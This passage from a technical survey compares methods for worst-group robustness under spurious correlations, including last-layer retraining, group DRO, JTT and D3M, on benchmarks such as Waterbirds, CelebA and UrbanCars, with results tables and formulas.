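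Fewer group labels may be enough. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports substantial gains even when the worst group makes up only a small part of the retraining data. Balancing only the classes, with no group labels in the retraining step, gave on average 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy over four datasets, compared with 76% without any balancing. If DFR's worst-group accuracy were 80%, these would correspond to accuracies of about 75% and 61%.

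How much group labels help varies widely between datasets. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists results for DFR with and without group labels. The labels raised WGA from 89.0% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 73.7% to 88.3% on CelebA. The two sets of results come from different implementations, which may explain part of the gap. CelebA is hard for class balancing because men make up only 6% of the blond people, and balancing the classes does not change that share.

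### The methods compared

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all these approaches together, except subsampling. The networks are a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the two image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, for the two text datasets. Most of the baseline figures come from the 2023 benchmark study by Yang and colleagues. Each cell gives WGA, then average accuracy.

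| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 84.1 | 62.6 / 95.1 | 63.7 / 85.4 | 66.8 / 80.9 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 88.8 | 89.0 / 91.4 | 70.6 / 81.8 | 76.0 / 81.1 |
| Reweighting by sampling | 77.7 / 89.4 | 87.4 / 92.0 | 73.3 / 82.2 | 72.3 / 77.2 |
| Reweighting in the loss | 86.9 / 91.8 | 89.7 / 91.9 | 72.5 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 81.0 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 91.0 / 92.3 | 90.4 / 91.9 | 69.6 / 83.3 | 68.5 / 81.7 |
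| SCER (new in 2025) | 91.2 / 92.1 | 91.4 / 92.7 | 74.0 / 81.7 | 76.8 / 80.4 |

All the methods, including ERM, used validation group labels to choose the final model. DFR also used them to refit the last layer, and group DRO, SCER and reweighting by sampling used group labels in training. Park and colleagues list reweighting in the loss as working without group labels, but Gourabathina and colleagues list it among the methods that train with them.

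Among the older methods, last-layer retraining performs best on the image datasets, reweighting by sampling on CivilComments, and group DRO on MultiNLI. Group labels help most where ERM has learned a strong visual shortcut, and help less on the text datasets.

### The cost in average accuracy

On CelebA, group DRO raises WGA by 26.4 points and lowers average accuracy by 3.7 points. The worst group, blond men, accounts for 180 of the 19,962 test images, so the gain in WGA means about 48 more correct answers. The drop in average accuracy means about 740 more errors overall, and the additional errors must fall on other groups.

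In the same table, average accuracy on Waterbirds rises with every method because the backgrounds in the test set are balanced. When Sagawa and colleagues weighted the test groups by their training shares, the averages were 97.0% for ERM, 95.1% for reweighting and 93.5% for group DRO. The apparent loss of average accuracy therefore depends on how the groups are weighted.

Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, explain the loss of average accuracy as a mismatch between the training objective and the test data. To do well on average in use, training should weight each example by how common such examples are in use, divided by how common they are in training:

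$$w(x,y) = \frac{p_{use}(x,y)}{p_{train}(x,y)}$$

If only the group proportions change between training and test, the best average performance comes from weighting each group by its test share divided by its training share. For the Waterbirds test set, the weights are about 10 for each group on the wrong background and about 0.5 for the others. Weights that make all four groups equal would give waterbirds on land a weight of 21, more than twice what the best average requires. If the proportions do not change, every weight should be one, which is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A developer who knows the future proportions and wants the best average can therefore weight each group by this ratio instead of training for the worst group.

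### How much depends on tuning

Differences in tuning can be larger than differences between methods. The reported WGA of plain ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 85.5%. Sagawa and colleagues got the lower figure with standard settings, while Idrissi and colleagues got the higher one by trying 50 combinations of settings and using group labels to choose among them. The higher figure exceeds the 78.6% for group DRO in the table above, but Park and colleagues report 90.7% for an early-stopped version of group DRO in a different setup.

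Drawing a group ten times as often is equivalent, on average over many batches, to multiplying its loss by ten. Yet the scores of these two forms of reweighting differ by nine points on Waterbirds.

Tuning can also reverse a ranking. Idrissi and colleagues found that on CelebA, reweighting the classes worked slightly better than subsampling them (82.9% against 79.9%). LaBonte and colleagues found the opposite using standard settings, about three times as many training steps as usual, and no early stopping. They note that careful early stopping seems to prevent the collapse they observed, but choosing when to stop requires group labels, which a developer who balances only the classes may not have. Subsampling is the safer choice for anyone who cannot tune extensively, as long as it does not shrink a rare group.

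### Do newer methods improve on balancing?

Park and colleagues' method, SCER, adds a penalty to group DRO. It averages the model's internal features within each group. The difference between the averages of groups with the same class but different attributes gives a spurious direction, and the difference between those with the same attribute but different classes gives a core direction. The penalty grows as the last layer relies more on the spurious direction and shrinks as it relies more on the core direction.

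SCER has the highest WGA on all four datasets in the table, but it beats the best older method on each by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. A developer who had to use one method on all four would gain more, since SCER averages 83.4% and DFR, the older method in the table with the highest average, reaches 79.9%. Part of SCER's lead may come from differences in setup, because Park and colleagues ran their own method but copied most of the baseline results.

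The advantage is clearer when a group is extremely rare or missing. Park and colleagues used colored handwritten digits in which color usually predicted the class. When color predicted the class 99% of the time, the smallest group had 138 of 30,000 training images, and SCER reached a WGA of 56.0%, compared with 45.4% for reweighting by sampling and 38.7% for group DRO. When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%, while reweighting, which had no examples of that group to weight, reached 16.3%.

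Two methods from 2026 make better use of a labeled validation set. One of them, *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), saves several versions of a network during training, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and then chooses the best. Developers usually choose a network before refitting, and may discard one with good features because its original last layer was poor. ProME reached an average WGA of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best rival method that used the same labels, although the rival results come from papers with different setups.

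*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the validation groups to weight individual training examples. The method builds a reference set in which the rare groups count for more. A training example gets a high weight if its features are close to those of reference examples from the same class. The network then needs only one round of training.

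Jo and colleagues' method addresses label errors, which balancing can amplify. This weakness doesn't show up on benchmarks with clean labels. If 2% of the 3,498 landbirds on land had the wrong class label, about 70 of them would be counted as waterbirds on land, along with the 56 real ones. More than half of that group would then be mislabeled, and balancing would give these errors more weight. Jo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many robust methods performed much worse under label noise, with or without group labels. They report that their own method still performs well even when the noise is concentrated in the minority groups.

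These improvements are modest on clean benchmarks with known groups, where a well-tuned simple method is usually within a few points of the best. They are larger where balancing has an obvious weakness, such as with missing groups or wrong labels.

### Should group labels be used in training?

The best argument for using group labels in training is the result on MultiNLI, where group DRO beats last-layer retraining by 7.5 points in Park and colleagues' comparison. These labels also let a developer specify exactly which groups matter. Gourabathina and colleagues, whose method doesn't use them, acknowledge that group-aware methods can be preferable when the list of groups is complete.

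However, someone has to label every training example with its group, and LaBonte and colleagues note that financial, privacy or fairness concerns can rule this out. On the two image datasets, last-layer retraining does at least as well with only a group-labeled validation set.

Group DRO can also fail when the list of groups is incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any set of groups includes at least one whose omission makes group DRO unreliable. Without that group, either ERM solves the reduced problem equally well, or some group DRO solution performs worse on the omitted group than ERM does. The result does not mean that every omission causes harm. The researchers tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, by giving each method only the patients' race or only their gender and measuring accuracy on combinations of the two. Group DRO's WGA was about 70%, compared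 with 74.5% with the full list, but results varied by more than seven points between runs, so the drop is uncertain.

Both figures are far above the 41.7% of ERM, but on these X-rays most of the apparent benefit of knowing the groups came from correcting the imbalance between the classes. Refitting the classifier with balanced classes and no group labels reached 74.6%.

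## What can be done when the groups are not labelled?

No training method can protect every possible group, because anyone can define a group after seeing the classifier's mistakes. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, point out that for any imperfect classifier, some assignment of group labels gives a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of zero. For example, if a classifier gets 97 of 100 test images right and the three errors are labelled as one group, its WGA is 0%. Retraining doesn't solve this, because the new classifier's errors can be grouped in the same way.

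A group is of no practical interest if its members have nothing in common except that one classifier got them wrong. The groups people care about, such as blond men or comments that mention a religion, have more structure. A method that works without group labels has to assume something about this structure, and it will help a group only if the assumption holds for it.

### Groups above a minimum size

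The weakest useful assumption is that every group that matters makes up at least a fraction α of the training data. This is the basis of CVaR DRO, which stands for distributionally robust optimization of the conditional value at risk. As Liu and colleagues write it, the method minimizes

$$\max_q \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \qquad \text{with } q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on training example i and the weights q_i are non-negative and add up to one. The cap on q_i keeps the maximum from putting all the weight on a single example. The worst case spreads the weight evenly over the αn examples with the highest losses, so the objective equals their average loss. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.0 and α is 0.5, the objective is (0.9 + 2.0)/2 = 1.45. No group containing at least half of the examples can have a higher average loss than this, whether or not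 anyone has listed it.

However, the examples with the highest losses rarely form a real group. Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR DRO selected during training. On CelebA, the best α was 0.00852, which corresponds to 1,387 images. The training set contains exactly that many blond men, but only 13% of them were among the selected images. On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, and waterbirds on land made up 1% to 10% of the selected fifth. Their share fluctuated during training, so the network never trained on them consistently.

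### Groups where an early shortcut fails

Other methods rely on simplicity bias. If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes will be concentrated in the groups where the shortcut fails. (A weak shortcut may leave no such pattern.)

Learning from Failure (LfF), as Liu and colleagues restate it, trains two networks side by side and deliberately makes one of them biased. The biased network uses the loss

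$$\ell_{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_B^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p_B is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Differentiating this loss shows that each example's effect on the network is its usual effect multiplied by p_B^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p_B = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual effect and one with p_B = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore fits the easy examples and largely ignores the hard ones.

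The other network, which becomes the final classifier, uses the ordinary loss but weights each example by

$$W = \frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D}$$

where p_D is its own probability for the correct label. This is the biased network's loss as a share of the two networks' combined loss. Suppose a waterbird on land has p_B = 0.1 and p_D = 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.77. A waterbird on water with p_B = 0.95 and p_D = 0.7 gets a weight of only 0.13.

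Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Just Train Twice (JTT):

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each of the collected examples repeated λ times.

The first network has to stop training early, because a fully trained one may classify every training example correctly. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the training data, and worse with fewer or more.

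By Liu and colleagues' figures, the Waterbirds error set contained roughly 257 images. These included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 70 landbirds on water, but more than half were waterbirds on water. On CelebA, about three quarters of the errors were blond women. JTT therefore works partly by giving more weight to the rare class. Its performance depends on the mix of groups in the error set, not on the particular images. WGA fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, but hardly changed (86.0%) when they instead swapped every image for a random one from the same group.

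Keeping the error set fixed, which is the main difference between JTT and CVaR DRO, also seems to matter. When a variant of JTT updated the set every 10 or 20 passes, WGA on Waterbirds fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. With an update every 50 passes, it was 88.6%. Liu and colleagues leave open why frequent updates lower WGA.

### Groups that form clusters

A network's internal features may reveal groups that its class labels do not distinguish. *No Subclass Left Behind*, by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, argues that the features must do this to some degree whenever the network is more accurate on one group than on another in the same class. The network's prediction depends only on its features, so if both groups had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ, and a larger gap means that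 the groups are easier to separate.

GEORGE trains an ERM network, clusters the features of each class separately, and then trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare groups with low accuracy. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones.

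Sohoni and colleagues proved that GEORGE's excess worst-group loss shrinks with more data at the same rate as if the group labels were known, provided that each group forms a distinct Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in a feature space that the method can recover. In their experiments, GEORGE reduced the worst group's error rate by over 23% on average, compared with 50% for group DRO with the true group labels. Clustering features from a large pretrained network improved the results, in some cases to the level of group DRO.

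The argument about accuracy gaps shows that the groups differ in some way, but a clustering algorithm may not split the class along that difference. If the faces in a class vary more in pose than in gender, the clusters may separate them by pose rather than by gender.

### Groups that depend on different training examples

Jain and colleagues look for the training examples that cause the failures and remove them. Their method, D3M, uses a datamodel, a simple function that predicts how a network would perform on a given image z if it were trained on a subset D of the data:

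$$f_z(D) \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z)$$

Here f_z is the network's log-odds for the correct class, and τ_i(z) is the contribution of training example i. Jain and colleagues estimate these contributions from the gradients of 100 networks, each trained on half the data.

D3M averages each training example's contributions over the validation images of each group g, and then combines these averages into a score that gives more weight to groups with a high loss L_g:

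$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{L_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{L_g}}$$

The two losses from the group DRO example, 0.2 and 1.2, again give weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A training example that contributes +0.02 to the easier group and −0.03 to the harder one scores 0.27 × 0.02 − 0.73 × 0.03 ≈ −0.017. D3M removes every example with a negative score and trains again. When the task was to predict age from CelebA photographs, balancing the groups removed 2.4 times as many images as D3M did.

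D3M needs group labels for the validation set. A variant, AUTO-D3M, replaces them with the assumption that predictions for a neglected group depend on different training examples than predictions for the rest of its class. Within each class, it finds the direction in which the training examples' contributions to the predictions vary most, and splits the validation images along it. Jain and colleagues set the split so that the worse-performing part always contains 35% of the class, though a real group may be much smaller.

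### Keeping the inferred groups in the classifier

The methods above use their inferred groups only during training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, June 2026) proposes neural classification trees (NCT), which build the groups into the classifier. The network starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each class splits into an "easy" output for the examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" output for those it got wrong. The network then trains on these finer labels, and the process can repeat. For a new image, the output with the highest score gives both the class and the easy or hard branch. On Waterbirds, the hard outputs captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land.

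Like JTT, this relies on simplicity bias. Let ρ be the share of examples with the usual pairing of attribute and label, and let ε be the probability that the initial network's prediction departs from the shortcut. Then the share of minority examples among its errors is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 0.049/0.068, or about 72%. That seems optimistic for Waterbirds, where slightly less than half of the errors made by JTT's first network came from the minority groups. The formula assumes the same ε for both classes, but that network often misclassified waterbirds even on water. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that severe class imbalance can fill a hard branch with examples from the majority.

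### How close do they come to group DRO?

The table lists worst-group accuracy from comparisons by Liu and colleagues (2021), Jain and colleagues (2024), and Garg and colleagues (2026). Garg and colleagues took the baselines listed here from their comparison from earlier papers.

| Comparison | Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
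| 2021 | CVaR DRO | Validation | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% |
| 2021 | LfF | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| 2021 | JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| 2021 | Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| 2024 | ERM | None | 57.9% | 45.9% | 67.2% |
| 2024 | JTT | Validation | 63.6% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| 2024 | AUTO-D3M | None | 81.0% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| 2024 | D3M | Validation | 87.2% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
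| 2024 | Group DRO | Training and validation | 72.5% | 90.6% | 77.7% |
| 2026 | ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | – |
| 2026 | GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | – |
| 2026 | NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | – |
| 2026 | Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | – |

Results differ too much between comparisons to rank the methods across them. JTT scores 86.7% on Waterbirds in one comparison and 63.6% in another, and group DRO's score varies by 19 points. Within each comparison, however, every method improves on ERM, and the best of them come within a few points of group DRO on CelebA. JTT closed on average 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO across four datasets. But its average accuracy on CelebA was lower, at 88.0%, compared with 92.9% for group DRO and 95.6% for ERM.

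These gains are sometimes small or absent. On a set of handwritten digits in which one digit was rare, NCT did no better than ERM (93.7% against 93.9%). On CelebA, GEORGE closed less than a third of the gap.

### The group labels in the validation set

Most of these methods are said to work without group labels, but this often refers only to the training set. Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method in their comparison by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then repeated the choice using average validation accuracy, with these results for WGA on the test set:

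| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for the validation set, all three methods did worse than plain ERM did with those labels (72.6% and 47.2%). Idrissi and colleagues found the same for group DRO.

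Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, call this loss the price of unawareness. They define it as

$$PoU = \frac{\text{best test WGA among all the settings tried}}{\text{test WGA of the setting with the best average validation accuracy}}$$

A price of 1 means that choosing by average accuracy does not lower the WGA, and a price of 2 means that it halves the WGA. The table gives the results for ERM, LfF, JTT and MaskTune. MaskTune hides the image regions that an ERM network relied on most, then trains the network further.

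| Method | Waterbirds, WGA chosen by average | Waterbirds, price | CelebA, WGA chosen by average | CelebA, price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 1.005 |
| LfF | 51.1% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 1.68 |
| JTT | 44.5% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 1.25 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 1.53 | 37.0% | 1.07 |

JTT did no better than ERM on Waterbirds, although one of the settings tried would have given it a WGA of about 60%. The accuracies are lower than in other studies partly because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and only 15% of the CelebA training images. They also weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the training proportions, because the balanced validation set would otherwise have provided group information indirectly, even if only the average accuracy was used.

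A high ratio can come with low accuracy. The highest, 5.26, was for LfF on colored digits, where even the best setting had a WGA of only about 16%. The ratio also slightly overstates how much validation labels help, because its definition picks the best setting by its test results, which no developer could do. But in Liu and colleagues' results, where both choices used validation data, the ratio still ranges from 1.2 for CVaR DRO on Waterbirds to 3.2 for LfF on CelebA.

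### Why average accuracy picks the wrong model

An ordinary validation set contains the same shortcut as the training set, so a model that uses the shortcut does well on both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also observed a period in training on Waterbirds when accuracy on bias-conflicting examples was rising while accuracy on bias-aligned ones temporarily fell. Suppose that 5% of the validation examples are bias-conflicting. If accuracy rises by 30 points on these and falls by 2 points on the rest, the average changes by

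0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.4 points

A developer who stops training when average accuracy starts to fall would stop just as the network was improving on the groups where it performs worst.

One way to avoid choosing settings without group labels is to use a method that adds none of its own. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose such a method, called TAB, which records the loss on every training example as a first network trains. It then sorts the examples of each class into two clusters by their loss histories, repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains again. On Waterbirds, TAB reached a WGA of 55.9%, which was higher than any competing method whose settings were chosen by average accuracy, but lower than JTT with its best settings. On CelebA it reached only 40.0%, while group DRO reached 85.7% even when its settings were chosen by average accuracy.

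Another way is to find a better substitute for worst-group accuracy. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, stop training when the difference in accuracy between the classes is smallest, which requires only class labels. This fails if the shortcut works equally well in every class, because a model that relies on it entirely will be equally accurate in every class. Garg and colleagues tune their trees by the lowest accuracy on any group the tree has found. This requires no group labels, but they used the standard Waterbirds validation set, whose balanced backgrounds still provide some group information.

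A few group labels may be enough. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 images, which would have included about 13 waterbirds on land. JTT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 86.9%. With a twentieth of the set, which would have included about 7, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was still enough (82.2%), although it would have contained only about 9 blond men.

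### Choosing a model with two examples per group

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested what happens with even fewer examples. They built eight image datasets with 800 training and 200 validation images each. The smallest groups had eight training and two validation images. The tasks included recognizing smiles, with a watermark as the misleading cue, and detecting cancer in tissue slides, with the hospital's typical coloring as the cue. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions.

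The study compared last-layer retraining, group DRO and three methods based on explanations of a network's predictions, but did not include JTT or LfF. For the methods that use group labels, Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average of the four group accuracies on the validation set. The developer in this experiment therefore has the group labels that the price of unawareness concerns, but very few examples to use them on.

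With two examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 40% of the group has a 16% chance of getting both examples right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97%. A model with 80% accuracy has a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two examples. Real candidates share training data, so their results are not independent, but a wide search still makes lucky scores likely.

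The experiments produced errors of this kind. P-ClArC, one of the methods tested, removes the direction that represents the spurious attribute from a network's features at a chosen layer. On one of the hair-color datasets, removing it at layer 1 looked best on the validation images, but removing it at layer 6 gave the highest test accuracy. On one of the smile datasets, group DRO had a WGA of 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with partly wrong ones. Wrong labels contain less information, so the improvement was probably luck. Delzer and Bender think such reversals most likely come from having only two validation examples per minority group.

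The partly wrong labels came from SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction. Errors in inferred groups can harm model selection as well as training. On the same smile dataset, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one small group, and 58% of those it assigned to the other, belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC, which penalizes a network for responding to the spurious attribute, reached an average group accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 68.7% with correct labels. However, another of its 20 top-ranked candidates would have done about as well as the best model found with correct labels. Training had produced a good model, but the mislabeled validation examples led to the choice of a worse one. On the hair-color datasets, SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background color instead of gender and gave no usable labels.

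The most consistent method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses no group labels. It alters an image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. In these experiments, the teacher was not a human expert but a substitute network trained on data without the spurious correlation. CFKD therefore still needs information about the core feature, which it gets from the teacher instead of from group labels.

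Delzer and Bender deliberately made the data scarce and applied group DRO and last-layer retraining to networks that had often already memorized the minority examples. These methods typically score higher on larger datasets than they did in this study. The problem with selection is more general, because it depends on the number of validation examples in the smallest group, not on the training method.

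### When the data suffice but the computation does not

Even with enough data and perfect model selection, finding the core feature may take too long. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The core feature predicts the label the same way in every environment, but the link between the spurious features and the label varies. The task is to recover the direction in the data that represents the core feature.

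They construct a family of such problems as follows. Each example has many ordinary coordinates, and the label Y depends on them only through a hidden combination of a few. They then add a spurious coordinate

$$W = \mu_e Y + \text{noise}$$

where μ_e differs between environments. An exhaustive search over candidate directions can find the hidden combination from a moderate number of examples, one that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the time it needs grows exponentially. Choosing 4 relevant coordinates out of 20 means checking 4,845 sets, while choosing 10 out of 1,000 means checking about 2.6 × 10²³. Zhou and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the combination even approximately, provided that a certain assumption holds.

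Zhou and colleagues assume that there is a sparse recovery problem in which the label depends on a few hidden coordinates that no polynomial-time algorithm can find. They also assume that examples of the problem can be generated without knowing the answer. These assumptions are motivated by the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a set of fully connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers widely assume that this is hard when the hidden set is small. But Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumptions from planted clique, so a proof that it is hard would not be enough to prove their result.

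In this construction, the spurious coordinate is easy to detect because its link with the label changes between environments. The theorem is mainly about the difficulty of finding the core feature, which should replace the spurious one, among the ordinary coordinates. Leaving out the environment labels would not make the task easier, since any algorithm that worked without them could also be used when they were available.

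The hardness result concerns the worst case, and the standard benchmarks do not seem close to it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Waterbirds and CelebA roughly satisfy a condition under which efficient methods work, because simple statistics, such as each feature's correlation with the label, reveal which features shift between environments. Last-layer retraining also shows that ERM networks often learn the core features of these datasets. When methods without group labels do poorly on these benchmarks, the cause is therefore more likely to be wrongly inferred groups or poor model selection than computational hardness.

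Another limit from the same paper matters more in practice. In the linear model that Zhou and colleagues analyze, no amount of data or computation can identify the core feature if the spurious features have the same link with the label in every environment. They advise developers to check how much these links vary and, if they vary little, to collect data from more diverse sources instead of more data from similar ones.

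## What happens when several spurious attributes occur together?

The experiments described so far mostly involve one spurious attribute, but a real photograph contains many possible cues. Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups. If |Y| is the number of classes and |A_m| is the number of values that attribute m can take, the number of groups is

$$K = |Y| \times |A_1| \times \dots \times |A_M|$$

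Two classes and M yes-or-no attributes give 2^(M+1) groups. The table shows the expected size of a single group in a dataset of 10,000 examples split evenly between the classes. The last four columns assume that each attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Attributes | Groups | Even proportions | No attribute misleads | One misleads | Two mislead | Three mislead |
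|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,500 | 4,750 | 250 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 1,250 | 4,512.5 | 237.5 | 12.5 | – |
| 5 | 64 | 156 | 3,869 | 204 | 10.7 | 0.6 |

With five attributes, half of the 64 groups have three or more misleading cues. These 32 groups would contain about 12 examples in total, and about 23 of the groups would be empty. A developer would need 3.2 million examples of a class to expect one in which all five cues mislead. Subsampling would keep about 100 of the 10,000 examples if there were two attributes, and none if there were five. The number of groups grows in the same way in audits of demographic intersections.

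### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two spurious attributes at once. Each image shows a car in the center, and the two attributes are the background and another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is either urban, such as an alley or crosswalk, or country, such as a forest or field road. The object is also either urban, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or country, such as a cow or horse. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses UrbanCars to test vision-language models.

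In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. The training set has 4,000 images per class, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each class therefore has about 3,610 images in which both cues match the car, 190 in which only the object matches, 190 in which only the background matches, and 10 in which neither does. The test set has equal numbers of images from all eight groups.

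Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy (WGA) is not informative enough here, because it reflects only the groups in which both cues mislead. They first compute an in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set. They then report three gaps, each of the form

$$Gap = Acc_{misled} - Acc_{in\text{-}distribution}$$

where the first term is the accuracy on cars for which only the background misleads, only the object misleads, or both do. A gap of zero is ideal. The table gives a selection of their results, in percent and percentage points.

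| Method | Attributes labeled in training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
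| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | None | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | None | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

ERM is right on only 28% of the cars with two misleading cues, which is worse than guessing. Methods with labels for one attribute close the gap for that attribute but widen the gap for the other. The most extreme case is subsampling with object labels, which is 33% accurate when only the background misleads, compared with 82% for ERM. Li and colleagues interpret this as a "Whac-A-Mole" problem, in which suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another.

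Labels for both attributes largely prevent this, but subsampling then leaves only about 80 training images, and in-distribution accuracy falls to 71.1%. General-purpose augmentation can also widen a gap. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, narrowed the object gap to −4.8 but widened the background gap to −45.0.

### Why one gap widens when another closes

Subsampling to balance the backgrounds leaves roughly 800 images, and the object still matches the car in about 95% of them, so it is as predictive as before. This explains why the object gap remains, but not why it grows.

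*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the growth with a model in which the evidence from independent cues adds up. In the earlier example, the core cue is right in 85% of cases (log-odds 1.73). Here the classifier also has two spurious cues, each right in 95% of cases (log-odds 2.94). The table shows the total evidence for the correct class when the core cue is right. The classifier is correct if the total is positive.

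| Misleading cues | Classifier uses all cues | Classifier ignores the background | Classifier ignores both spurious cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.62 | 4.68 | 1.73 |
| Background only | 1.73 | 4.68 | 1.73 |
| Object only | 1.73 | −1.21 | 1.73 |
| Both | −4.15 | −1.21 | 1.73 |

At first, a correct background cancels out a misleading object, so the core cue determines the prediction. Once the classifier ignores the background, the object outweighs the core cue, even though the weight on the object hasn't changed. Meanwhile, the total for the worst group rises from −4.15 to −1.21. Alavi proved that, in this model, removing one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can make the classifier misclassify other groups it previously got right.

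Li and colleagues' results fit this account well. They tested four methods, once with labels for only the background and once with labels for only the object, and accuracy on cars with two misleading cues rose in all eight cases. The model also predicts that a classifier that ignores the background will be equally accurate on cars with a misleading object whether or not the background is also misleading. After subsampling by background, these accuracies were 56.2% and 56.8%.

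Alavi also tested the theory on photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds that matched the class in 90% of the training images. ERM had a WGA of 66.5%. Training on images with randomized backgrounds raised WGA to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing only the watermark raised WGA to 85.8% and lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomizing both raised WGA to 98.2%.

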